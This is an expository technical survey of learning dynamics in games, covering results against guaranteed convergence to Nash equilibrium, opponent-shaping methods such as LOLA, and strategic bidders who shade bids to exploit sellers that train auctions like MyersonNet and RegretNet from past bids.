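One of their proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two actions and each wanting to choose a different action from the next player. In equilibrium everyone mixes 50–50, and player 1's equilibrium probability depends only on the payoffs of player 3, who wants to mismatch player 1. A slight change in those payoffs could move player 1's probability to 51 per cent and leave the other two at 50. Player 1's rule cannot depend on player 3's payoffs, so for the rule to work in all these games, player 1 must rest at 50, at 51 and at every nearby value while the others are at 50. Player 1's diagonal entry in J is then zero, and the same holds for the other two players. The eigenvalues of J add up to the sum of its diagonal, which is zero, so they can't all have negative real parts.

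Hart and Mas-Colell assume nothing about rationality, so making the players more rational does not help if the rule stays uncoupled. They note that, similarly, no process for adjusting market prices is guaranteed to reach equilibrium prices in general if each price responds only to its own market. But they also list families of games in which some uncoupled rules do converge, including two-player zero-sum games, where a player that knows its own payoffs also knows its rival's.

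Randomness and memory weaken the result. Hart and Mas-Colell show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a non-random equilibrium with certainty wherever one exists, though they do so by search and not by following a gradient. Toonsi and Shamma (2023) add memory to gradient play itself in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They show that for any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player mixes over all its actions, some rule converges from nearby starts, but that every such rule fails in some game. In *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, Toonsi and Shamma (2025) construct pairs of games such that no rule in their class can learn the mixed equilibrium of both. Memory therefore helps, but the players have to fit the rule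 to a game whose payoffs they only partly know.

Some equilibria are saddle points, where J has eigenvalues with positive real parts as well as negative ones. For example, let both players receive −x²/2 − 2xy − y²/2. At x = y = 0, either player loses by moving alone, but both gain if one raises its strategy and the other lowers its own by the same amount. The eigenvalues are −3 and 1. Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry prove that if payoffs are twice differentiable, J is bounded and all players use the same, small enough step size, the starting points from which gradient play converges to a saddle have measure zero. Play from a randomly chosen start will therefore almost surely not converge to a saddle, even if it starts very close to one. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium where each player's payoff curves strictly downwards in its own strategy is never a saddle and always attracts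 nearby play. The xy game has no such curvature, so this guarantee doesn't cover it.

In *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) measure how often equilibria are saddles in games where several players control one linear system and each has a quadratic cost. They first prove that every rest point of policy gradient is an equilibrium, provided that the policies keep the system stable and its starting states vary in every direction. Rest points that aren't equilibria therefore can't explain a failure to converge. The researchers then draw 1,000 random two-player games for each of many parameter settings. Depending on the setting, between 0 and 25 per cent of the games have an equilibrium that is a saddle. In two of these games, they start the players near the equilibrium, and play moves away and settles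 into a cycle. Unlike in the xy game, the average strategy over the cycle is not the equilibrium. The percentages depend on how the games were drawn, so they are not estimates for auctions.

The broadest of these results applies even to rules that use every player's payoffs. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) consider any continuous, deterministic rule that maps the current mixed strategies to the next ones and rests at every equilibrium. They count a rule as convergent if it has a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls along every path outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each connected piece of that set. They give a two-player game with three actions per player in which no rule of this kind converges, in continuous or discrete time. The game's equilibria form a closed loop. If every path descended to the loop, the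 rule would continuously shrink the space of all mixed strategies into a thin ring around it, which is impossible because that space has no hole.

A loop of equilibria requires a numerical coincidence in the payoffs. Milionis and colleagues prove that every game without such coincidences has a convergent rule, which is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. But the players must already have found that equilibrium. Settling for approximate equilibria does not always solve the problem. Their preprint *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) shows that, for a set of games of positive measure, no rule that treats all approximate equilibria as final converges to the set of them. With payoffs between 0 and 1, this holds when "approximate" means that no player can gain more than a set threshold by changing strategy alone, for thresholds up to about 0.09.

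Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, therefore look for the obstacle in computation. They conjecture that if every step of a rule is quick to compute and the rule converges in all games, then finding an equilibrium is an easy problem, which few computer scientists believe. The conjecture is hard to prove because a rule with quick steps might still need exponentially many of them. They do prove that if a rule has quick steps and converges in all games, it cannot also have a Lyapunov function that is quick to compute, unless two classes of problems that most researchers believe to be different are the same.

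All of these theorems rule out a guarantee of convergence for every game, or for every game in some large family. None of them implies that learning fails in a particular market, but they do mean that any proof of convergence has to use something specific about the market. The two bidders with linear shading converge near their equilibrium even though their rule is uncoupled, deterministic and without memory. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) lists cycles, chaos and topological impossibility among the known results, then proves a positive result about average play in one kind of first-price auction.

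### Changing the update

One can also change how the players step. In the extragradient method, both players take a trial step, measure their gradients there, return to where they were and move along those gradients. In the xy game, this multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √(1 − h² + h⁴) at each step. With h = 0.1, the distance halves in about 139 steps, while ordinary gradient play doubles it in about the same number. The distance shrinks because the trial point lies further along the circle, and the gradients measured there point slightly inwards when followed from the starting point.

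Optimistic gradient play has a similar effect without the trial step. Each player remembers its previous gradient and moves by h(2gₜ − gₜ₋₁), which extrapolates the latest change in the gradient one step ahead. In the xy game with h = 0.1, the distance halves in about 137 steps. The rule is still uncoupled, but the 2003 theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell does not cover it because it uses memory. Milionis and colleagues leave open how far their theorem extends to rules of this kind.

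In a market, a trial step requires a round of real sales at strategies that neither side intends to keep, with both sides experimenting at once. Either method also requires both sides to adopt it. If only one player in the xy game is optimistic, the distance from the rest point still grows, although it now takes about 13,600 steps to double.

Milionis and colleagues cite convergence guarantees for optimistic and extragradient methods in zero-sum games. Most extensions beyond zero-sum games assume monotonicity or the weaker Minty condition, which limit how far the players' joint gradient can point away from equilibrium. According to Bichler and colleagues, first-price auctions satisfy neither condition. These methods therefore have no general convergence guarantee in first-price auctions, though they may well converge in practice.

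A different remedy is to let one side learn faster, but with two players and one parameter each, this does not change whether an equilibrium passes the linear test for stability. Suppose player 2's step is r times player 1's. In continuous time, a rest point attracts nearby play if the determinant of the rescaled Jacobian is positive and the sum of its diagonal is negative. The factor r does not change the sign of the determinant. At an equilibrium neither diagonal entry is positive, so r does not affect whether their sum is negative either. In the xy game, unequal rates only turn the circle into an ellipse.

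Unequal learning rates can, however, make false rest points unstable. In the earlier example where player 2 settles at its worst choice, the diagonal entries are −2 and 1. If player 2 learns more than twice as fast as player 1, the sum of these entries, each multiplied by its player's learning rate, becomes positive and the pair spirals away. In a game with two players and one parameter each, unequal rates cannot make a saddle equilibrium attracting, because its determinant is negative whatever the ratio of the rates. With more players or more parameters, they can change whether an equilibrium attracts, and can make some saddles attracting.

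If the difference in speed is very large, the fast player is always close to its best reply, and the slow player in effect faces a rival that adjusts at once. This arrangement, called two-timescale learning, works only if the fast player has a definite best reply to settle on. In the inspection market without friction, a fast buyer would swing between inspecting everything and inspecting nothing.

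*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient for Sequential Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2019) proves convergence in a related setting where one player leads and the two update in sequence. The players reach the equilibrium from any permitted start if the leader uses a suitably rescaled gradient, but the game must be zero-sum and linear-quadratic. An auction platform that resets its reserve price monthly while bidders adjust hourly has a similar separation of speeds. Its game is not zero-sum, though, because seller and bidder both lose when the reserve price prevents a profitable sale.

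## Whether a learner anticipates the other side's response

A platform may reset its reserve price each month using the previous month's bids. A bidder can look for the best bid against the current reserve, treating it as fixed, or it can work out how its bids will change the next reserve. These two ways of learning can lead to opposite outcomes, even in a market with one buyer and one seller.

### One buyer, one seller, one price

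Suppose the buyer's value v is uniform on [0, 1] and the buyer reports a·v, where a is at most 1. The seller posts a price p and sells at that price if the report is at least p. A sale requires v to be at least p/a, which has probability 1 − p/a. The seller's expected revenue is p(1 − p/a), and its direct gradient with respect to p is 1 − 2p/a, so the seller moves its price towards a/2.

The buyer gains v − p at every value from p/a to 1, which adds up to

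U(a, p) = 1/2 − p − p²/(2a²) + p²/a.

The buyer's direct gradient is p²(1 − a)/a³, which is positive whenever a is below 1. At a fixed price, as in a second-price auction, shading only makes the buyer miss profitable purchases.

If both sides follow their direct gradients, they can rest only at a = 1 and p = 1/2. The game Jacobian there has rows (−1/4, 0) and (1, −2), so its eigenvalues are −1/4 and −2. Both are negative, so nearby play converges to this point in continuous time. In discrete time, when the buyer is truthful, each step of size h multiplies the price's distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2h. If h exceeds 1, the price overshoots further each time until it passes 1. Nothing sells at a price above 1, so the seller's gradient is zero and the price stays there.

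Now let the buyer count on the seller replying with p = a/2. Its utility becomes 3/8 − a/4, which falls as a rises. The anticipating gradient is

dU/da = ∂U/∂a + (∂U/∂p)(dp/da) = (1 − a)/(4a) − 1/(4a) = −1/4.

The direct gradient still pushes the buyer towards honest reports, but the value of a lower price always outweighs this push. The buyer therefore lowers its reports towards zero, and the price falls with them.

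With honest reports, the buyer earns 1/8 and the seller 1/4. As a approaches zero, the buyer's payoff rises towards 3/8 and the seller's falls towards zero. In both cases a sale happens when v is at least 1/2, so the total payoff is always 3/8 and shading only moves money from the seller to the buyer.

The buyer can't profitably reduce a, the fraction of its value that it reports, all the way to 0. At a = 0 every price earns the seller nothing, so the seller has no definite reply. If the seller's step size h is fixed, learning can fail even before a reaches 0, because the price settles only while h is below a. With a step size of 0.1, for example, the price doesn't settle if the buyer reports less than a tenth of its value, and it eventually ends up above every report.

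### Measuring the payoff after the seller retrains

The buyer can follow the anticipating gradient without knowing the seller's algorithm, as long as it measures its payoff after the seller has responded. For example, suppose a buyer faces a price of 0.4 and explores fractions around a mean of 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it tries 0.9 and 0.7, the score-function formula weights the resulting payoffs by 10 and −10.

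| When the buyer measures its payoff | Payoff at 0.9 | Payoff at 0.7 | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the seller changes its price | 0.179 | 0.165 | +0.07 |
| After the seller retrains | 0.150 | 0.200 | −0.25 |

Both rows use the same draws, weights and update rule, but the buyer raises its reports in one and lowers them in the other. A bidding program that scores each strategy on the same day's sales therefore learns to be truthful, while one that holds each strategy until the seller has responded learns to bid below its value.

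Hu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for auctions in which the seller learns a Myerson auction from the bids. If all bidders follow only the direct gradient, they converge to truthful bidding. Their own method captures the rest of the gradient by simulating the seller's retraining inside the bidder's program. Nedelec and colleagues instead run the seller's complete training for each sampled strategy and record the bidder's utility afterwards. Their bidder needs no model of the seller but must know when the seller has finished learning, a problem they leave for later work. Both methods require many rounds of the seller's learning, real or simulated, for each estimate.

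### Who leads

In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to a strategy and the follower then chooses its best reply. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader plays the strategy that is best for it given how the follower will reply, and the follower plays that reply. Classical auction theory makes the seller the leader, because the seller announces the rules and the bidders respond. Nedelec and colleagues reverse these roles, so the bidders choose which bid distribution to show the seller, and the seller's algorithm replies with a mechanism.

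In the posted-price model, a leading seller gains nothing over simultaneous play. The buyer's best reply to any price below 1 is to report honestly, so the seller still chooses 1/2. The buyer gains a great deal by leading. If the rules required a to be at least 0.1, the buyer would choose 0.1 and earn 0.35, and the seller would earn 0.025.

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that when both sides are learning, which one leads depends on how often each updates. They study a decision-maker, such as an email provider with a spam filter, and people who adapt to its rule. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their emails weekly, the spammers' results depend on how the filter reacts to each change, so the spammers lead because they update more slowly. They also cite ride-hailing drivers who log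 off together, wait for the pricing algorithm to raise fares and then return.

The slower side must still use a gradient that accounts for the other side's response. If a buyer adjusts yearly and the seller adjusts daily, the buyer always faces p = a/2, but it still climbs to a = 1 if it follows the direct gradient. In the analysis by Zrnic and colleagues, the slower side therefore tries slightly altered rules and measures its loss only after the other side has adapted. If this loss is a convex function of the rule and the faster side has time to adapt fully between updates, the average excess over the leader's optimum shrinks at least as fast as the number of updates to the power −1/4. At that guaranteed rate, halving the excess takes sixteen times as many updates. Their simulations ran for 50,000 updates of the slower side, with 100 or 200 updates of the faster side between each.

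A leader that knows the follower's payoff function can calculate the follower's response instead of waiting to observe it. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) do this by differentiating the condition that the follower's gradient is zero. In the posted-price model, that condition is 1 − 2p/a = 0, which gives dp/da = p/a = 1/2. The leader uses this derivative in its own gradient. The method relies on the follower learning on a faster timescale than the leader.

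Fiez and colleagues also show that ordinary simultaneous play can converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium that is not a Nash equilibrium. One example is the zero-sum game from the previous section in which player 2 settles at its worst choice. Player 1's best reply to y is x = −y, and substituting it turns player 2's payoff into −y²/2, which is highest at y = 0. So y = 0 is player 2's best choice if player 1 always plays its best reply, even though it is the worst choice if x stays fixed.

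Leading does not always hurt the other side. In one model of Zrnic and colleagues, a decision-maker predicts outcomes by linear regression while people alter their recorded features to raise their predictions. When people can move their features by up to 2 units, both sides do better if the people lead. The avoidable part of the decision-maker's error is then 0.25 times the squared size of the true coefficients, instead of 0.4 times. In the posted-price model, leading cannot benefit both sides, because the total surplus is the same for every a once the seller has replied.

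### Opponent shaping

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA, which anticipates a single gradient step by the other player. For the buyer in the posted-price model, it works as follows:

1. Predict the seller's next step from its direct gradient: Δp = η(1 − 2p/a), where η is the step size that the buyer assumes, called the look-ahead rate.
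2. Approximate the buyer's payoff after that step as U(a, p) + Δp · ∂U/∂p.
3. Differentiate with respect to a, counting the effect of a on Δp. This adds a shaping term, η · (∂U/∂p) · (2p/a²), to the direct gradient.
4. Take a step along the sum, let the seller take its own step, and repeat.

At a = 1 and p = 1/2, the direct gradient is zero and the shaping term is −η/2, so the buyer starts to shade. It stops where a(1 − a) = 2η, if such a point exists.

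| How far the buyer looks ahead | a | Price | Buyer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.250 |
| One step, η = 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.153 | 0.222 |
| One step, η = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.194 | 0.181 |
| Full reply | towards 0 | towards 0 | towards 0.375 | towards 0 |

When η is above 1/8, no rest point remains, and a buyer that looks ahead even one step shades its bid towards zero. How far it shades depends partly on the look-ahead rate, which the buyer assumes and which may differ from the seller's actual step size.

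Forecasting the price does not by itself stop the buyer from returning to honest reports. LookAhead, a related method, uses the same forecast Δp but treats it as independent of a, so it has no shaping term. Once the price has settled, the forecast is zero and the buyer follows only the direct gradient, which leads back to honest reports.

LOLA needs the other player's parameters and the mixed second derivative of that player's payoff. Foerster and colleagues estimate the derivative from samples by multiplying the scores of both players' policies, and they infer unknown parameters from the opponent's past actions. They tested LOLA in a game where two players collect coins and taking a coin of the other player's colour hurts that player. Agents with access to each other's parameters picked their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, and agents that inferred them did so about 60 per cent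 of the time.

The best-known LOLA result concerns the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, but defecting is always better in a single round. Two direct-gradient players averaged −1.98, while two LOLA players averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. When a LOLA player met a direct-gradient player, the LOLA player earned −1.28 and the direct-gradient player earned −1.54.

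Anticipation helped both sides there because strategies could depend on the other player's past moves. A similar bargain would help both sides in the posted-price model. If the buyer reported honestly and the seller charged 1/4, the buyer would get 0.281 and the seller 0.188, and both would do better than at η = 0.1. But the buyer's strategy is a fixed fraction and the seller's is a fixed price, so neither can promise to reward good behaviour and punish bad.

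Later shaping methods need less computation or do without a model of the opponent. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes *Advantage Alignment* as adding a term to the usual policy gradient that favours actions good for the opponent after play has gone well for the learner. The method works with PPO. Other methods learn over a horizon long enough to include several of the opponent's updates, much like a bidder that waits for the seller to retrain. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) tests shaping between language models. In the prisoner's dilemma, shapers cut their own cooperation faster when they faced more cooperative opponents, and they had to spend longer encouraging opponents that began by defecting before they could exploit them.

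Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, get agents to cooperate without an explicit shaping term. Their agents play half their games against other learners and half against randomly drawn fixed strategies, without being told which kind of opponent they face. To do well, an agent must work out its opponent's strategy during the game and adapt, which makes it open to manipulation by an opponent that learns across games. Agents trained against such adaptive opponents learned to extort them, and when two extorting agents then trained against each other, they became cooperative. Agents trained only against other learners ended up defecting.

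### When both sides anticipate

LOLA assumes that the other player follows its direct gradient, which is false when two LOLA players face each other. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, show the consequences in the tandem game, where two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem choose how hard to pedal, x and y. Their payoffs are 2x − (x + y)² and 2y − (x + y)². Riders who follow their direct gradients reach x + y = 1, where their payoffs average zero. Two LOLA riders each pedal harder, wrongly expecting the other to ease off. With a look-ahead rate of 0.1, they settle at x + y = 4/3, where their payoffs average −4/9.

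In the posted-price model, one-step anticipation by both sides has a milder effect. The seller now keeps its price slightly above a/2, since a higher price strengthens the buyer's direct incentive to report honestly. With η = 0.1 on both sides, a settles at about 0.73 instead of 0.72. If both sides anticipated fully, no sale would take place, because the seller would hold its price at 1/2, expecting the buyer to give in, and the buyer would report less than half its value, expecting the price to fall.

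Having each player anticipate an opponent that also anticipates may not fix this, because *COLA* (Willi, Letcher and colleagues, 2022) shows that the regress may not end. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1 and both riders at zero, the planned step grows from 2 to 6 to 14 to 30 as each level of anticipation is added. Willi and colleagues therefore train neural networks to find a consistent pair of update rules, in which each player correctly predicts the other's update. Even these rules can move players away from the original rest points, so the mistaken model of the opponent is not the whole cause of the problem. Consistency does improve stability in the xy game of the previous section, where linear rules of this kind converge at any look-ahead rate, while LOLA diverges at rates above 1.

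At low rates, anticipation can stop the circling in that game. If both players use LOLA with the full derivative, with the step size and look-ahead rate both set to 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium halves in about 46 steps instead of growing as it does under ordinary gradient play.

Letcher and colleagues propose a compromise, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), which reduces the weight on the shaping term near a rest point. They prove that if all players use SOS with small enough steps and start near a rest point that satisfies a stability condition, they converge to it. The rest point with honest reports and a price of 1/2 satisfies this condition. The guarantee is a drawback for the buyer, because a method that returns more reliably to the rest points of direct gradients leaves the buyer less to gain by leading.

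### When the buyer can count on a reply

A buyer that leads gives up some payoff now for a lower price later, so its patience matters. If it cuts its fraction from 1 to 0.8, its payoff falls from 0.125 to 0.117 until the seller retrains, then rises to 0.175. The early loss is small because honest reporting is optimal at a fixed price, and small departures from an optimum reduce the payoff only slightly.

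How far should it go? Let the buyer discount each retraining period by a factor λ, and let the seller reply fully after one period. The current period then has weight 1 − λ and all later ones together have weight λ. The buyer stops shading further where

(1 − λ)(1 − a)/(4a) = λ/4,

which gives a = 1 − λ. A buyer that values the next period half as much as this one reports half its value, and one that discounts by only a tenth reports a tenth. Hu and colleagues derive their method for the limit in which λ approaches 1, where only the final response matters. Other researchers have obtained truthful bidding by assuming that bidders care much less about the future than the seller does, an assumption that Nedelec and colleagues consider artificial. It seems reasonable for someone who buys twice a year, but not for an advertising intermediary that bids all day.

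If the seller sets one price from the pooled reports of many buyers, a buyer that supplies a share w of the reports moves the price only w times as much as a sole buyer would. If that buyer anticipates the seller's response, the slope of its payoff at honest reporting is −w/4 instead of −1/4.

Rivals in the same auction also reduce the incentive to shade bids. Nedelec and colleagues consider n bidders with uniform values, all but one of them truthful, in a Myerson auction that the seller fits to the bids. They calculate that the slope for the remaining bidder is −(2ⁿ − 1)/(n·2ⁿ⁺¹), which equals −1/4 for a single bidder and about −0.05 for ten, and conclude that the incentive to shade fades as bidders are added. It does fade in absolute terms, but the utility from truthful bidding shrinks too. With ten bidders, the best linear shading still raises the strategic bidder's utility by about 30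 per cent, from 0.0090 to 0.0118 per auction. That gain might well matter to a bidder in billions of auctions.

Finally, the seller may stop responding as bidders expect. It can set each bidder's reserve price using only the other bidders' bids, so that no bidder influences its own reserve. Nedelec and colleagues note that this works only when bidders have similar values, so it fails against a dominant bidder, whose reserve matters most. A seller that knows the buyer's learning rule may also try to choose its strategy by anticipating how the buyer will respond.

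The seller can instead fix its price. If it returns to 1/2 permanently, a buyer that has shaded to 0.4 is as stuck as the bidders who bid 40 per cent of their value in the Myerson auction, unless the buyer still explores widely.

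## Sellers that learn their rules from the bids

To maximise revenue from several bidders, a seller needs a virtual value function for each bidder rather than a single price, and in practice it can estimate these functions only from past bids. Two neural-network designs, MyersonNet and RegretNet, learn an auction by gradient steps on revenue. The main experiments in which bidders and seller both learn use one of these two as the seller.

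### MyersonNet

Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, introduced both designs. MyersonNet sells a single item. For each bidder it stores an increasing function that turns a bid into a score, and it applies the rules of the Myerson auction to these scores instead of to virtual values. An auction of this form is incentive compatible for any choice of increasing functions, because a bidder's own bid decides whether it wins but never what it pays. Training can therefore ignore incentives and simply raise revenue:

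1. Build each score function from straight lines with positive slopes (50 per bidder in the experiments), taking the maximum within groups of lines and then the minimum across groups. The result always increases and is easy to invert, which the payment rule requires.
2. Run the auction on a batch of sampled bids. During training each bidder gets a share of the item proportional to the exponential of 1,000 times its score, so that revenue has no jumps.
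3. Move the slopes and intercepts along the gradient of average revenue, and repeat.
4. After training, restore the exact rule that the highest positive score wins.

In a one-parameter version of the running example, both bidders have the score b − r, so the seller tunes only a common reserve r. If they bid truthfully, revenue is 1/3 + r² − 4r³/3 and its gradient is 2r(1 − 2r). With a step size of 0.5, a reserve of 0.3 moves to 0.42, and further steps approach 1/2, the reserve in the Myerson auction. For the full network, Dütting and colleagues report revenue of 0.531 with three uniform bidders, equal to the optimum, and 2.305 with five bidders whose values have different ranges, where the optimum is 2.314.

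### RegretNet

Nobody has a general formula for the best auction of several items, so RegretNet builds in less structure. One network outputs each bidder's probability of getting each item. A second outputs what fraction of its bid for those items each bidder must pay, so a truthful bidder never pays more than its expected value.

Nothing in these networks guarantees incentive compatibility, so the training objective includes a penalty for violating it. The penalty depends on each bidder's regret, which here means the most the bidder could gain by misreporting while the rules and the other bids stay fixed. To estimate it, the program takes a false report and improves it by 25 gradient steps, separately for every bidder in every sampled sale. The seller then takes a gradient step on

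revenue − Σ λᵢ · regretᵢ − (ρ/2)(Σ regretᵢ)².

Every 100 steps, each weight λᵢ rises by ρ times that bidder's regret, and ρ also rises during training, so training concentrates first on revenue and later on incentives. For two bidders and two items with uniform values, Dütting and colleagues obtained revenue of 0.878 with regret below 0.001, while the best auction from two earlier incentive-compatible families earned 0.862. With one bidder and two items, RegretNet earned 0.554, which is above the 0.550 maximum for incentive-compatible auctions and is possible because a small amount of regret remains.

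### Why truthfulness fails across rounds

Dütting and colleagues train on values sampled from a known distribution. A seller on a real platform has only bids, which may not be truthful even if each round is incentive compatible, because a bidder can gain by influencing the rules of later sales.

Suppose a bidder whose value v is uniform on [0, 1] shades linearly, bidding αv with α < 1. The seller sees bids spread evenly between 0 and α and computes the virtual value 2b − α, which equals α(2v − 1). As in the posted-price model, a lone bidder's price falls to α/2, but the bidder still gets nothing at values below 1/2, where its virtual value is negative. Shading also shrinks its positive virtual values, so it loses more often to a rival.

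A bidder can do better with a curved strategy. For any increasing strategy β, the survey by Nedelec and colleagues gives the virtual value that the seller will compute as

h(v) = β(v) − β′(v) · (1 − F(v))/f(v).

The bidder can also choose the h it wants and solve for the bids that produce it. Suppose a lone buyer with a uniform value bids truthfully above 1/2 and bids 1/(4(1 − v)) below it. Then h is zero at every value below 1/2, and the seller earns 1/4 at any price between 1/4 and 1/2. If the seller chooses 1/4, it sells every time, and the buyer's utility is 1/4, double the 1/8 from truthful bidding. The seller's revenue is the same in both cases. Slightly higher low bids would make 1/4 strictly the best price for the seller.

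In this technique, called thresholding, the buyer bids above its value when the value is low. It takes a loss on some purchases in exchange for a lower price on all the others. A bidder that judged each sale separately would never do this.

### One strategic bidder against a retrained seller

Nedelec and colleagues tested how far a bidder could exploit such a seller without knowing its algorithm. Their seller uses MyersonNet, all values are uniform on [0, 1], and every bidder except one is truthful. The strategic bidder explores by drawing its shading factor from the fixed-variance normal distribution described earlier. It measures each factor's utility only after the seller has trained a new auction on the resulting bids, so its score-function estimates approximate the anticipating gradient. Nedelec and colleagues also ran the method on a three-parameter family of thresholded strategies.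 The table gives the strategic bidder's utility, followed by the seller's revenue.

| Bidders | Second-price without reserve, truthful | MyersonNet, truthful | MyersonNet, linear shading | MyersonNet, thresholded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.168 / 0.33 | 0.083 / 0.417 | 0.169 / 0.304 | 0.181 / 0.368 |
| 3 | 0.083 / 0.500 | 0.057 / 0.530 | 0.100 / 0.46 | 0.115 / 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.05 / 0.60 | 0.040 / 0.612 | 0.064 / 0.570 | 0.069 / 0.587 |

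Compared with truthful bidding under MyersonNet, linear shading raised the bidder's utility by 104, 75 and 60 per cent for two, three and four bidders, and cut revenue by 27, 13 and 7 per cent. Thresholding raised utility by about 118, 102 and 72 per cent and cut revenue by 12, 7 and 4 per cent. (The 20 per cent gain for three bidders in the paper's text is relative to the second-price auction without a reserve.) Both the bidder and the seller did better under thresholding than under linear shading, because thresholding lets the seller sell items that a reserve would otherwise have kept back.

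The strategic bidder even did better under MyersonNet than in a second-price auction with no reserve (minimum price). The learned reserves still exclude truthful rivals with low values, so the strategic bidder faces less competition.

Did the bidder's learning converge? An exact calculation gives a partial check. With three bidders the best linear factor is 1/3, worth 0.101, and with four it is about 0.55, worth 0.064. The learned utilities of 0.100 and 0.064 match these. With two bidders, utility as a function of the factor α is

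U(α) = (1/4)(3/4 − α/12 − α²/3),

which keeps rising towards 0.1875 as α falls to zero. The reported utility and revenue correspond to a factor of about 0.37, so the bidder stopped well short of the optimum. Thresholding fell short too. The paper includes a formula for the best reply to truthful rivals, and with one rival it amounts to bidding almost nothing at every value. The bidder then wins whenever the rival's value is below 1/2 and earns 0.25, while the learned strategy earned 0.181.

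There is little reason to expect cycling in this set-up. The rivals never change and the seller always finishes training, so the bidder optimizes a fixed function, like a single learner in a fixed environment. Nedelec and colleagues note that several bidders could run the method at once, but they do not try it.

A seller also needs bids before it can train. In one variant, the seller collects them in second-price auctions without a reserve, and the bidder counts its utility there as well. Shading only lowers the bidder's utility in those auctions. Against one truthful rival, the best linear factor rises from nearly zero to 0.325 if this first stage makes up a quarter of all sales, and to 0.625 if it makes up half. A longer collection stage brings the bids closer to the bidder's true values, but the seller goes without a reserve for longer.

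### The same attack on RegretNet

For two items, Nedelec and colleagues used RegretNet as the seller and gave the strategic bidder a separate shading factor for each item. The percentages in this table compare shading with truthful bidding under RegretNet, and the other entries again give utility, then revenue.

| Bidders and values | Second-price without reserve, truthful | RegretNet, truthful | RegretNet, shading | Change in utility | Change in revenue |
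|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, uniform | 0.336 / 0.666 | 0.149 / 0.882 | 0.306 / 0.696 | +105% | −21% |
| 2, exponential | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.504 / 1.481 | 0.574 / 1.443 | +14% | −3% |
| 3, uniform | 0.166 / 1.000 | 0.096 / 1.034 | 0.148 / 0.985 | +54% | −5% |
| 3, exponential | 0.666 / 1.666 | 0.249 / 1.804 | 0.294 / 1.801 | +18% | −0.2% |

The 54 per cent gain belongs to three bidders, although the paper's introduction attributes it to two.

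These results are rougher than those for one item. The seller was retrained only once for every three bidder updates, to save time. The bidder explored with a variance of 0.05, ten times the variance in the linear-shading experiments with one item, and the utilities are averages over these noisy strategies. The seller's auction was also not optimal, since with three uniform bidders it earned 1.034 from truthful bids, less than the 1.0625 that a separate Myerson auction for each item would have earned. The experiment shows that RegretNet can be manipulated, but the exact percentages depend on how well both sides were trained.

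### When everyone updates in turn

Retraining the seller from scratch for every strategy a bidder tries is unrealistic in a live market. In the experiments of Hu and colleagues, the seller uses MyersonNet, and the seller and each bidder update only once per round.

Their theorem that direct-gradient bidders end up truthful applies here, because every auction the seller announces is incentive compatible. The seller therefore trains on truthful bids, and learning converges to the Myerson auction, which is the best outcome for the seller.

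Their own method, PG, leads elsewhere. The letters stand for pseudo-gradient, not policy gradient. In each round a bidder using PG does the following:

1. It generates a set of small random changes to its strategy.
2. For each change, it simulates the seller's retraining on a private copy of MyersonNet, holding the other bidders' strategies fixed.
3. It computes its utility against the retrained copy, subtracts its current utility and divides by the size of the change.
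4. It moves in the direction with the largest positive result.

The bidder needs to see everyone's bids and the seller's parameters, and it must know how the seller learns.

### Two equilibria of the bidders' game

If the seller always finishes learning before the next round of bidding, it acts as a fixed rule that maps the bidders' strategies to an auction, and only the bidders remain as players. Hu and colleagues state two equilibria of this game for two bidders with uniform values, one for linear shading and one for any increasing strategy.

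Take linear shading first, with one bidder using the fraction a and the other using c, where a is at most c. Their virtual values are a(2v − 1) and c(2w − 1), where w is the rival's value. The first bidder can win only if v is above 1/2, and it then wins with probability (1 + a(2v − 1)/c)/2. Its expected payment is its virtual value times that probability. Averaging over v gives the utility

U(a, c) = (1/4)[3/4 − a/2 + 5a/(12c) − a²/(3c)].

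Differentiating with respect to a and then setting a = c gives the gradient when both bidders shade equally:

(1/4)[5/(12a) − 7/6].

It is zero at a = 5/14, or about 0.357. Larger deviations do not help either, so this is the linear equilibrium. Each bidder earns 73/336, about 0.217, and the seller earns 25/168, about 0.149. Both bidders would earn more, up to 7/24 each, if they both cut their fractions further, but below 5/14 either one can profit by outbidding the other.

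Bidders that start near the equilibrium also converge to it if both take small steps of equal size along this gradient, each accounting for the seller's response and treating the other bidder as fixed. The game Jacobian at 5/14 has eigenvalues of about −0.82 and −1.38. Because both are real and negative, the two fractions approach 5/14 without circling it. This assumes that the seller retrains fully between steps, which MyersonNet only approximates because it updates once per round.

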